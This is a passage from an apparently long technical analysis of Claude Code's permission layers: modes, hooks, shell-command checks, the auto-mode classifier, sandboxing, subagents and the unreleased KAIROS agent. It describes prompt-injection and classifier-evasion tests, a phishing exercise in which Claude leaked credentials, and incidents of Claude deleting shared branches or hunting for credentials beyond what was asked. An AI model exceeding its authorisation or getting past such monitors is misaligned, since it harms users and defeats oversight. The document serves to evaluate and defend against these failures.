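| plan | Public | Claude writes a plan first, and changes wait for the user's approval |
| acceptEdits | Public | File edits and seven file-handling commands run inside the working directory, and the user decides the rest |
| dontAsk | Public | The harness refuses it |
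| bypassPermissions | Public | It runs, with a few exceptions |
| auto | Conditional on a build flag | The auto-mode classifier decides |
| bubble | Internal | A subagent passes the question to its parent's terminal |

Some of the mode names are misleading. The dontAsk mode is stricter than the default mode, though a user might expect it to approve everything. The seven commands that acceptEdits allows include `rm`, so someone who turned it on to avoid confirming edits has also approved deletions in the working directory.

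*Permission System* describes auto as a mode for Anthropic's staff only. That looks doubtful, because Liu and colleagues found two sets of instructions for auto mode's classifier, one for staff and one for everyone else. Customers certainly have the mode now. According to Anthropic's page on permission modes, interactive terminal sessions normally start in auto from version 2.1.283 onward. The interface now uses the label Manual for the mode that the code calls default.

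In the code that *Permission Pipeline* quotes, a session in plan mode skips the same prompts as bypassPermissions if the user has made bypassPermissions available. The harness then does little to stop Claude from editing files during planning and relies mostly on the model to follow its instructions. Anthropic's current documentation describes the same behavior for interactive terminal sessions.

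### What bypassPermissions doesn't bypass

*Permission System* says that in bypassPermissions a tool "runs unconditionally", and *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* says that the mode approves everything. The code contradicts both. *Permission Pipeline* lists four checks that come before the bypass:

- The tool's own permission check refuses the call.
- The tool needs an answer from the user.
- An ask rule covers that particular command, such as `Bash(npm publish:*)`.
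- The call would change a protected file or folder.

The function also checks rules that deny a whole tool before it checks for the bypass, so the bypass can't override them. Liu and colleagues likewise say the mode skips most prompts, but not all.

The protected locations include `.git`, `.vscode`, `.claude` and the files that a shell runs at startup. An agent that could freely edit `.claude` could rewrite its own permission rules, and one that could edit a startup file could make a command run the next time the user opened a terminal. *Permission System* adds that the harness ignores capitalization when it compares these names, because macOS and Windows usually treat `.claude` and `.Claude` as the same folder.

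Anthropic has since loosened this protection. In November 2026 its documentation said that bypassPermissions also skips the prompts for writing to `.git` and `.claude`. Deny rules still applied, and Claude Code still asked before running a command it recognised as deleting something like the entire home folder, unless the user had turned that prompt off. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside a container or virtual machine where Claude Code can't cause damage. A company can disable the mode.

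### From request to decision

Suppose Claude wants to run `npm test` to see why auth.test.ts fails. The user is in the default mode and has no rule for the command. Combining the accounts by Liu and colleagues and *Permission Pipeline*, the call goes through these steps:

1. Before calling the model, the harness removes any tools that the rules ban completely. Bash remains.
2. The model requests `npm test`, and the harness runs any PreToolUse hooks. These can block the call, require a prompt or rewrite the command.
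3. The harness looks for deny and ask rules that cover the whole Bash tool.
4. The Bash tool parses the command and checks it against the more specific rules.
5. The harness applies the checks that even bypassPermissions can't skip.
6. It runs the call immediately if the mode is bypassPermissions or an allow rule covers the whole tool. Neither is true here, so the result is "ask".
7. In dontAsk the harness would now refuse the call, and in auto it would consult the classifier. In the default mode, it passes the call to the permission handler.

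The handler therefore deals only with calls that are still waiting for an answer, as *Permission and Security Model*, another guide chapter, also explains. It has four paths:

| Path | When the harness uses it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The agent is directing other agents | Hooks and the classifier finish before the user sees a prompt |
| Worker | The agent is one of a group | Separate code for workers tries to settle the request |
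| Early classification | The call is a shell command and a build flag is on | The harness waits briefly for a check that it started earlier, and a confident approval avoids the prompt |
| User dialog | The other paths haven't settled the call | The terminal asks the user |

*Inside Claude Code's Source Code* says that workers automatically refuse any action that needs a prompt. The code in *Permission Pipeline* links this refusal to a setting for agents that can't show prompts, so being a worker may not be the deciding factor.

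*Permission System* found that up to four sources can answer the dialog for `npm test` at the same time: the user, a hook, a classifier for shell commands, and a reply from another device through claude.ai or a messaging app. The code uses the first answer and ignores the rest. If the classifier approves the command first, a tick appears and the dialog closes after three seconds if the user is in that terminal window, or after one second otherwise. This avoids a wait, but it could confuse someone who is still reading the command.

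### What the model learns from a refusal

When a rule or the classifier blocks a call, the harness sends the refusal and the reason back to the model as the result of that call, and the loop continues. If a rule blocks `npm test`, Claude might read the test and the login code to look for the bug, or tell the user that it couldn't run the test.

Liu and colleagues call a refusal a "routing signal rather than a hard stop", and say that the model then tries a safer alternative. That is the intention, but the harness doesn't guarantee it. The model may look for another command with the same effect, which the rules then have to catch too. Including a reason helps, because "the tests would change the live database" gives the model much more information than a bare refusal.

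In the current version, a user who chooses No can add a comment, which the harness gives to the model as the reason. If the user refuses a call in the main conversation without adding a comment, Claude Code ends the turn. A PermissionDenied hook can also advise the model on what to try after the auto-mode classifier refuses a call.

### Why a hook can't lift a ban

A PreToolUse hook can return "allow", but the harness still checks the deny and ask rules afterwards. If a hook approves every npm command and a company rule denies `npm publish`, Claude can't publish the package. The hook's approval skips the permission prompt only when no deny or ask rule matches the action.

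Anthropic says this keeps deny rules in force, including those a company sets for its employees. Hooks can come from many places, including plugins and skills the model uses. If a hook's approval were final, installing a plugin could override a company's security policy.

A hook's refusal overrides an allow rule, so someone who wants almost every shell command to run without a prompt can allow `Bash` and write a hook that blocks the few exceptions. Because the hook is ordinary code, it can check the whole command in ways that a pattern can't.

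A PermissionRequest hook runs only when a call needs approval, and it can answer on the user's behalf. This is especially useful for background agents, whose approval requests might otherwise all be refused.

Anthropic has since added an exception to this order. Claude Code now supports mods, extensions that run inside the program, and a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. By default, it can't do this on a machine with company-managed settings or in a session with a Team or Enterprise login. Other users need to trust a mod much more than they would have needed to trust a hook in the leaked version.

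### Why shell commands need their own checks

The Edit tool's input names one file, which the harness can compare with a rule about files. A shell command is harder to check because it can run several commands in a row, send the output of one to another, write to a file, or construct a new command while it runs. If the harness compared only the first few words with a rule, permission for `npm test` could also cover whatever came after it.

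Claude Code therefore parses the command into a tree with a tool called tree-sitter. *Permission System* describes three possible results:

- **The command is simple enough to analyse.** The harness checks each part against the rules.
- **The command is too complex.** Part of its meaning may depend on something that happens only when it runs. The harness applies the deny rules and then normally asks the user.
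- **The parser isn't available.** The harness uses an older method based on text patterns.

The command `git status && npm test` runs `npm test` if `git status` succeeds. Claude Code can run the whole line without asking only if it could run each part without asking. `git status` qualifies because it only reads, but `npm test` needs an allow rule. A deny rule that matches either part blocks the whole line.

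Some commands run their input as code, so the harness checks for them by name even when a command parses cleanly. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code also checks that file against the rules for editing.

These checks can't make up for an allow rule that is too broad. `Bash(python:*)` approves any Python program, so it covers nearly anything the user could do. *Security Without a Sandbox*, a blog post about the source, says Claude Code prevents users from creating such rules. According to the other accounts, the harness only suspends them while the user is in auto mode. *Rule System* includes a Python rule of this kind among its examples of saved approvals.

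Deny rules for shell commands have the opposite weakness, because a differently written command can often run the same program. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Guidance from the University of Vermont says Claude can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through a program it starts in the shell, and a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. A user who needs a guarantee that Claude can't reach a secret file should therefore add isolation.

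It's also easy to write a pattern that doesn't match what its author expects. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex catches such mistakes by letting rules include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which it tests when it loads the rule.

### Why a resumed session asks again

Claude Code keeps session-only permissions in memory, so they aren't in the record on disk. When someone resumes or branches a session, the harness rebuilds the permissions from settings files and command-line options, and asks the user again about anything they don't cover.

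Liu and colleagues consider this a deliberate safety choice. Whether a user approves an action depends on the circumstances at the time. Someone might let Claude edit freely on an experimental branch on Friday, then resume the conversation on Monday with the main branch open. Restoring Friday's permission would spare them a prompt, but it would apply an old decision to different files.

According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, which is closer in date to the snapshot, if a user chooses not to be asked again about a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that still applies to that project in later sessions. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. In a new session, Claude might therefore run `npm test` without asking but need permission to edit `auth.ts`.

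Circumstances can also change after a user saves a shell rule. `npm test` may run a different script on Monday from the one the user approved on Friday. Anthropic seems to have accepted that risk because repeating the same prompt in every session would be tedious, and it reports that users accept 93% of prompts anyway.

### Three layers or seven

The published counts of Claude Code's safety layers cover different mechanisms:

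| Mechanism | Liu and colleagues | Barbaste and colleagues | *Permission System* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing banned tools | Yes | | |
| Permission rules | Yes | | Yes |
| Permission mode | Yes | | Yes |
| Hooks | Yes | Yes | |
| Auto-mode classifier | Yes | Yes | |
| User dialog | | Yes | |
| Sandbox | Yes | | Yes |
| Not restoring old approvals | Yes | | |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** | **3** |

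Barbaste and colleagues focus on who or what can answer a request for permission. *Permission System* lists the main controls that a user or company can set. Liu and colleagues' list of seven covers almost everything that limits the agent, but it leaves out the user dialog.

Other accounts count steps in the code: six in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, seven in *Permission Pipeline* and eleven in *Permission and Security Model*. The seven steps in *Permission Pipeline* aren't the seven layers that Liu and colleagues describe.

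Liu and colleagues overstate the independence of the layers they describe. The harness uses the same rules and matching code to remove banned tools and to check calls later, so a deny rule with the wrong tool name fails in both places. Claude Code now warns about many such mistakes at startup. Another layer, not restoring old approvals, is a good precaution but doesn't examine tool calls.

The number of layers also depends on the user's settings. If someone used the leaked version in the default mode without hooks, a classifier or a sandbox, only the rules and their own judgement could block a command that Claude requested.

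## Automated approval and sandboxing: what replaces the user's attention

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands that a coding agent requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. To test attention more directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell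 from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. That could explain the low rate overall, but not the decline within a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, which suggests that many experienced users watch Claude work and step in when something looks wrong. That approach is reasonable for edits to auth.ts, which are easy to undo. It works less well for a command that deletes a database, since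 the user may notice only after it has run.

Many people no longer get most permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions, the mode that skips nearly every check.

If users approve prompts mostly out of habit, adding more prompts will probably make each one less effective. Claude Code uses the auto-mode classifier and the sandbox as substitutes for the user's attention.

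### What the classifier reads

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. The source leaked a week later, so the snapshot shows a very early version of the feature.

Many tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the model read files, search and edit inside the project without this check, because those actions either change nothing or are easy to review afterwards. Commands allowed by a narrow permission rule, such as one for `npm test`, also skip it. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

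The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also reads the project's CLAUDE.md instructions. The harness removes Claude's explanations from the classifier's input, so that Claude can't get an action approved with a claim such as "the user already agreed to this". It also removes tool results, which could contain hostile instructions from a file or web page.

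Suppose that while fixing auth.test.ts, Claude reads a file with a planted instruction to upload the project's passwords. The classifier receives the request to fix the test and Claude's command to send the passwords to an outside address, but not the file. Those two inputs should be enough for it to block the command.

Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it can't tell whether Claude found a name in a list or made it up, as when Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job. When Anthropic tried adding Claude's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which Claude is trying to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

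A separate check, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results on the company's servers before Claude sees them. If a result looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning. An attacker has to get past the probe, persuade Claude to act and get the action approved by a classifier that doesn't receive the attacker's text.

### Two stages and three answers

The classifier's first stage answers with a single token, yes or no, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the tool runs. Otherwise, a second stage reads the same text and reasons about it before deciding. Nearly all of that text is already in the prompt cache, so most of the second stage's computation goes to the reasoning.

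Liu and colleagues found three possible results in the snapshot: allow, deny, or require manual approval. With each denial, the harness sends Claude an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. A script started with `claude -p` has no user to prompt, so it stops.

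The harness adds either the staff or the public permission template to a shared base prompt, depending on the user type. A setting can make it use the public template for staff too, which would let Anthropic's engineers test the rules that customers get.

Anthropic wrote more than 20 default rules for blocking actions, partly from a log of its own incidents. In one, an engineer asked Claude to "clean up old branches" and Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server. In another, Claude hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. The user's goal was legitimate both times, so the classifier has to determine whether the user authorised the particular action, which is harder than detecting a dangerous command.

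### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test | Actions | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

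The second stage can only turn a block into an approval, so it reduces false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. This is probably a good trade for users who would otherwise turn the checks off. If a long session sends 500 harmless actions to the classifier, both stages together would wrongly block about two, while the first stage alone would block more than 40.

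The 17% is the most important figure and the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

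Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than running with no checks, but arguably worse than careful manual review. The study of paid testers suggests that careful review is rare. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. This was probably an easier test than the 52 overeager actions, because a dangerous command substituted for an ordinary one is unlikely to resemble anything the user requested.

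### What has changed since the leak

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. On 14 August Anthropic began making it the default for individual subscribers and the Team plan, and later versions start in auto mode on every plan. The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now check actions as part of the main model request. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies that action.

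Some rules have become stricter. The classifier should now never approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also receives the project's current git status before a command that could discard unsaved work. The user can still override most other blocks, but only with an explicit request.

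Anthropic's original list blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode now allows this by default in the repository where Claude is working, though it still checks what the push contains. A team that wants a person to approve each push has to add an ask rule.

Anthropic also published several new tests, which it ran or paid for:

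- **Attacks designed to beat the classifier.** Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic made changes based on some of them, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept one set of attacks secret, and the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, while newly missing about 2% of those it had caught.
- **Hostile instructions in outside content.** Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.
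- **Real sessions.** Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The Trajectory Labs result is limited evidence of auto mode's effect, because attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the permission checks off, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

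The comparison of real sessions is also weak evidence for auto mode, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. The comparison includes only flagged sessions, so it can't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### What the sandbox adds

The classifier predicts whether an action is acceptable, and the sandbox enforces limits even if that prediction is wrong. Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can read files across the machine but write only inside the project, and it can't use the network. These limits also apply to any program the command starts.

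If Claude runs `npm test` in the sandbox, a malicious test script could still damage the project, but it couldn't change files elsewhere or send anything over the network. Claude Code can therefore run most sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

That figure counts interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts might also help users pay more attention to those that remain, but Anthropic doesn't report whether this happened.

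In the snapshot, the function shouldUseSandbox() determines whether a command runs inside these limits. Liu and colleagues report that it checks whether the sandbox is on, whether the call has opted out, and whether the command matches a list of exceptions.

The sandbox has several gaps. Soldani notes that hooks, local MCP servers and Claude's built-in file tools run outside it, as do commands that Claude gets permission to retry without it. On Windows, the sandbox works only if the user runs Claude Code inside Microsoft's Linux environment. Private files remain readable unless the user blocks them, and Anthropic warns that any permitted network connection could leak data the agent can read.

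The sandbox can still help when the classifier has nothing to detect. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction, among routine ones, to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The user had apparently asked for this, so a check based on the user's intent found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped it.

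### Do the layers fail independently?

Layered defence is useful because one layer can catch what another misses. Suppose a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and a sandbox fails to contain 20%. If those failures are independent, 3.4% of dangerous actions get past both. But if the sandbox fails on every action the classifier misses, 17% get through, the same as with the classifier alone.

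The phishing exercise supports layering, since a network limit doesn't depend on who requested the upload. The study of paid testers gives a less encouraging result for human review combined with the classifier:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught six. Perhaps both missed some commands because those commands looked harmless. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and it would have brought back every prompt.

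Liu and colleagues also point out that the classifier uses tokens and analysing a shell command takes time, so pressure to make Claude Code faster or cheaper could weaken several layers at once. They cite security researchers who found that, in one case, a limit meant to keep the program responsive reduced its checking of commands. Anthropic has since stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's tokens, which gives users less reason to turn it off but gives Anthropic more reason to limit what it spends on running it.

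Some layers can fail together. A part of Claude Code outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so a careless approval can both authorise a command and remove its limits. The classifier and Claude also read the same CLAUDE.md file, so a misleading instruction there could influence both. They may share other blind spots because both are Claude models, although the published tests don't measure this.

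Layers are still useful. Liu and colleagues suggest asking how many layers have to fail together and whether they share a cause, which is a better test than counting them. By that standard, the classifier and a network limit are a stronger combination than the classifier and a tired user.

### Flaws that came before the checks

Layers also have to be active before a project's code can run. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code from a project run before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust the folder. Liu and colleagues discuss two of them, which the security company Check Point found. Even sound permission rules wouldn't have helped, because Claude Code hadn't started applying them.

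Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings. Liu and colleagues report that Anthropic patched the two they discuss within weeks, so the leaked version should already have included those fixes.

The paper concludes from these flaws that a diagram of the permission system shows which checks a tool call passes through, but not when each check starts working. Hooks and MCP servers make the timing harder to get right because they give a project more ways to run code at startup.

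### Other ways to limit the damage

Other agents rely less on judging each action:

| Approach | Example | What it handles well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | SWE-Agent, OpenHands | Damage to the rest of the machine | Shared files and permitted network connections |
| Undo through Git | Aider | Bad edits to the project | Effects outside the project |
| Control over who can reach the agent | OpenClaw | Messages from strangers | Mistakes on behalf of an approved person |

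Users can also run Claude Code in a container, which encloses the whole agent, including the hooks and file tools that the built-in sandbox leaves out. The main advantage is that the user doesn't have to judge individual commands. But containers take more work to set up, and the agent can still damage the code it is working on because it needs access to the project.

Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, because many Cowork users can't read shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic originally ran the agent loop there too, but Cowork was then unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It later moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. The isolation also prevents a company's usual security software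 from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine.

Developers already know Git, and it makes comparing versions and reversing a bad edit easy. However, Soldani points out that Git doesn't protect untracked files, and that Claude Code's own file snapshots miss files changed only by shell commands. Someone also has to notice a bad edit before they can undo it.

OpenClaw has a different problem because people can contact it through messaging apps, so it first decides who may send it instructions, using pairing codes and lists of approved senders. Its developers assume each installation has one trusted operator and say it doesn't safely separate hostile users who share an installation. OpenClaw also has lists of permitted tools and a sandbox that is off by default. Without those, checking the sender does little to prevent harm when an approved person asks the agent to read a malicious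 web page.

A harness can combine these approaches. Barbaste and colleagues consider Codex's safety design the fullest of the eleven harnesses they studied, with permission rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and sandboxing on three operating systems. Mini-SWE-Agent is at the other extreme, limiting only cost and the number of steps. Those limits stop a runaway session, but they don't prevent a harmful command on the first step.

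## Subagents, teams and the unreleased background agent

So far, a single agent has done all the work on auth.test.ts. Claude Code's main agent can also start a subagent, which has its own context window and handles part of the task. Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven harnesses on this kind of coordination and put Claude Code at the top of the range and Aider, which has only one agent by design, at the bottom.

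It's easy to confuse a subagent with a skill or with a second session:

| | Context window | What the model knows at the start | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Usually the current one | The whole conversation | Nothing, because the work stays in the conversation |
| Subagent | A new one | The task description and the subagent's own instructions | The final reply |
| Fork | A new one that starts with the parent's history | The parent's conversation so far | The final reply |
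| Separate session | A new one | Whatever the user provides | Nothing by default |

A skill that explains how to test login code helps the agent already working. A subagent is more useful for work, such as a search through 40 files, that produces a lot of text the main agent won't need again.

Since the leak, Claude has gained the ability to list the user's other sessions on the same machine and send them messages, according to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*.

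### How Claude hands over a task

The model starts a subagent by calling the Agent tool, which older versions called Task. Liu and colleagues found up to six built-in types in the snapshot, depending on feature flags and on how the user runs Claude Code:

| Type | Job |
|---|---|
| Explore | Searches and reads, without the tools for writing and editing files |
| Plan | Writes a structured plan |
| General-purpose | Handles anything else |
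| Verification | Runs tests and other checks |
| Claude Code Guide | Answers questions about Claude Code |
| Statusline-setup | Sets up the status line in the terminal |

Users can add subagent types by putting text files in `.claude/agents`. The main text of each file becomes the subagent's system prompt, and a header can set its tools, model, permission mode, hooks and maximum number of passes.

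Suppose the main agent needs to understand the login module before it fixes the test:

1. The model calls the Agent tool, chooses Explore and writes a task, such as "Find where the login code sets a token's expiry time".
2. The harness looks up the Explore definition and puts together its instructions and permitted tools.
3. It starts another agent loop with a new context window. The subagent can't see the main conversation, so the task has to include any error message or file name it needs.
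4. The subagent searches and reads. The harness checks the permissions for each of its tool calls and saves its messages in a separate file.
5. The subagent's final reply goes back to the main agent, along with some metadata.

If the subagent reads 60,000 tokens of code and replies in 1,000, the main conversation grows by about 1,000. The user still pays for the 60,000, so this saves space in the main context window more than it saves money. In frameworks where agents share their full history, task descriptions don't need to be as careful, but every extra agent gives all the others more to read.

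The main agent also has to rely on the reply. If the subagent misses a second place where the code sets the expiry time, its summary won't show the gap. A user can find the full record on disk, but the main model sees it only if it searches for it.

### Forks start with the parent's conversation

Other subagents start with fresh context, but a fork inherits the parent's prompt and conversation, so the model doesn't have to explain the background again. The fork's first request starts with the same text as the parent's last one, so it can also reuse the parent's prompt cache.

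But the fork sends the inherited history with every call. A 100,000-token history costs about $1 to read from the cache over 20 calls on Claude Opus 4.6, and it fills half of a 200,000-token window before the fork starts. A fork therefore makes sense for a short side task that depends on the earlier discussion, while an ordinary subagent is probably cheaper for a long search that doesn't depend on it.

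Forks were behind a flag in the snapshot. With the flag on, leaving out the subagent type could start a fork instead of a general-purpose subagent. Anthropic's documentation now covers forks as an ordinary feature.

### Separate working copies

By default, a subagent has its own conversation but uses the same files as its parent. If both edit the same file, one can overwrite the other's work.

To prevent this, the harness can start the subagent in a Git worktree, a second working copy of the project that shares the same version history. The subagent can then try a risky fix without changing the original files, and someone can merge the fix later. Liu and colleagues point out that this needs no software beyond Git.

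Unlike a container, a worktree doesn't protect the rest of the machine. A subagent in one can still run a command that affects files elsewhere or a remote database, unless the permission rules or the sandbox stop it. A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, so the subagent may have to install the project's dependencies before `npm test` will run.

The snapshot had a third option, which ran the subagent on a remote machine, but only Anthropic's staff could use it.

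### Which permissions a subagent gets

A subagent normally inherits the permission rules of the parent's session. If the code that starts it supplies a list of allowed tools, that list replaces the session's rules, so the subagent doesn't inherit every approval the user gave the parent. Permissions a developer set through the Agent SDK still apply.

A subagent's definition can specify a permission mode, but the harness ignores it when the parent is in bypassPermissions, acceptEdits or auto mode. Liu and colleagues explain that those modes take priority because the user chose them deliberately.

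If someone defines a code reviewer that runs in plan mode, and a colleague starts it from a session in acceptEdits, the reviewer runs in acceptEdits instead. It would be safer to leave the editing tools out of the reviewer's definition.

Subagents that the parent waits for can show permission prompts, but by default background subagents can do so only in bubble mode. When a background subagent can show prompts, the harness waits for the hooks and the auto-mode classifier to finish before showing one, so that it interrupts the user less often.

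### Coordinator mode

The snapshot also contains a mode in which the main agent directs other agents, called workers, instead of doing most of the work itself. A repair of the login system would go through four phases:

1. **Research.** Several workers investigate different parts of the code at the same time.
2. **Synthesis.** The coordinator reads their reports and works out what needs to change.
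3. **Implementation.** Workers make the changes.
4. **Verification.** Workers test the result.

Anthropic wrote much of this coordination as instructions in the coordinator's prompt. The harness starts the workers and delivers their reports, but the model decides how to divide the work, when it has enough information and whether a report is good enough to use.

This makes the process easy to change, since a developer can rewrite a paragraph instead of a scheduling program. The coordinator can also skip the research for a one-line fix. A fixed graph of steps, as in LangGraph, would need a separate path for that.

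The coordinator can also skip verification when it shouldn't, or send workers a confident misreading of what the others found. There is good reason to have a separate agent do the checking because, according to Anthropic guidance quoted by Liu and colleagues, agents asked to evaluate their own work "tend to respond by confidently praising the work". But a team that needs the tests to pass would still have to enforce that with a hook.

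Barbaste and colleagues found that developers of several harnesses moved rules about agents' behaviour from prompts into configuration between April and July 2026. Rules for coordinating agents may also move into configuration, though the finding wasn't specifically about coordinators.

Anthropic has since released a feature that closely resembles coordinator mode. Its *Projects redesigned* (2026) announced a beta on 17 September in which a coordinator divides up a goal, directs parallel threads and reviews the results. Each thread is a cloud session with its own branch and copy of the project. If two threads change the same code, someone has to resolve a merge conflict, as with any other pull request. The resemblance doesn't prove that the beta and coordinator mode share any code.

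*Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) describes running a similar arrangement by hand for months. The coordination took a weekend to build. Keeping the shared memory accurate was harder, because a memory can preserve a decision without recording that someone later reversed it, and every thread that relies on the old decision will make the same mistake. This is one practitioner's experience, but the problem would apply to any coordinator that gives many workers the same information.

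### Agent teams

In an agent team, several full Claude Code sessions work together. One is the lead, and the others can message each other directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends teams for work such as testing competing explanations of a bug, and a single session or subagents for edits to the same file.

The lead puts tasks on a shared list, where each is pending, in progress or completed. A teammate with nothing to do takes the next task that nobody has claimed and that isn't waiting for another task. Two teammates could try to take the same one at the same moment, so Claude Code uses a lock file:

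1. A teammate locks the list before claiming a task.
2. If another teammate already holds the lock, it has to wait.
3. Once it has the lock, it marks the task as taken and releases the lock.
4. The next teammate sees the updated list and chooses something else.

Liu and colleagues note that this is slower than a dedicated message system, but it requires no extra software and lets a user inspect the team's state by opening a few text files. The lock protects only the list, so two teammates with different tasks can still edit auth.ts at the same time.

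Some of the controls are weaker than they sound. A teammate that starts in plan mode sends its plan to the lead for approval, but Claude Code approves it as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through permission checks. Hooks offer firmer control. For example, a hook can stop a teammate from marking a task as completed until the tests pass.

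Anthropic says teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the teammates run in plan mode. It attributes this to each teammate having its own context window, and says usage is roughly proportional to team size. But it doesn't give the size of the team behind the figure, the tasks, or how much more work the team completed, so the figure isn't a reliable multiplier for budgeting. Anthropic recommends keeping teams small, using a cheaper model for the teammates, and shutting teammates down when they finish.

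In October 2026, teams were still experimental and off by default. Turning them on also changes ordinary delegation, because any subagent Claude names then starts as a teammate, with a few exceptions. A user can therefore end up with a team, and its costs, without asking for one.

### What the KAIROS code contained

Subagents and teams work on tasks the user requests. KAIROS (Greek for "the right moment"), the unreleased feature that attracted the most attention, was for an agent that stays active and looks for things to do.

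The most detailed account is *Kairos*, an anonymous online guide to this part of the source. It describes a build flag and a second check with Anthropic's servers when the program starts. If both allow it and the user has trusted the folder, Claude Code changes in several ways:

- **Ticks.** When no messages are waiting, the harness can send the model a short prompt so that it can decide whether to act.
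- **Sleep.** The model can pause until the next tick or message.
- **Messages.** The user sees only what the model sends through a special messaging tool. Ordinary text replies stay hidden.
- **Events.** The agent can receive updates about pull requests and messages from services such as Slack and Discord.
- **Memory.** The agent writes a daily log, which a nightly process turns into organised notes.

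All subagents run in the background in this mode. Otherwise, an agent that had been offline might start several overdue jobs one after another, and the user would have to wait for all of them before getting a reply.

According to the blog post *KAIROS*, the scheduler allows up to 50 tasks, saves them to disk so they can survive a restart, and deletes them after seven days by default.

Claude Code can also request permission through a messaging app when the user is away from the computer. The user replies "yes" or "no" with a five-letter code, which uses a 25-letter alphabet and so has about 9.8 million possibilities. But *Kairos* warns that an attacker who took control of the program connecting Claude Code to the messaging app could forge an approval. Claude Code therefore accepts messages only from programs on an approved list, and the permission feature was off by default.

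### What readers inferred

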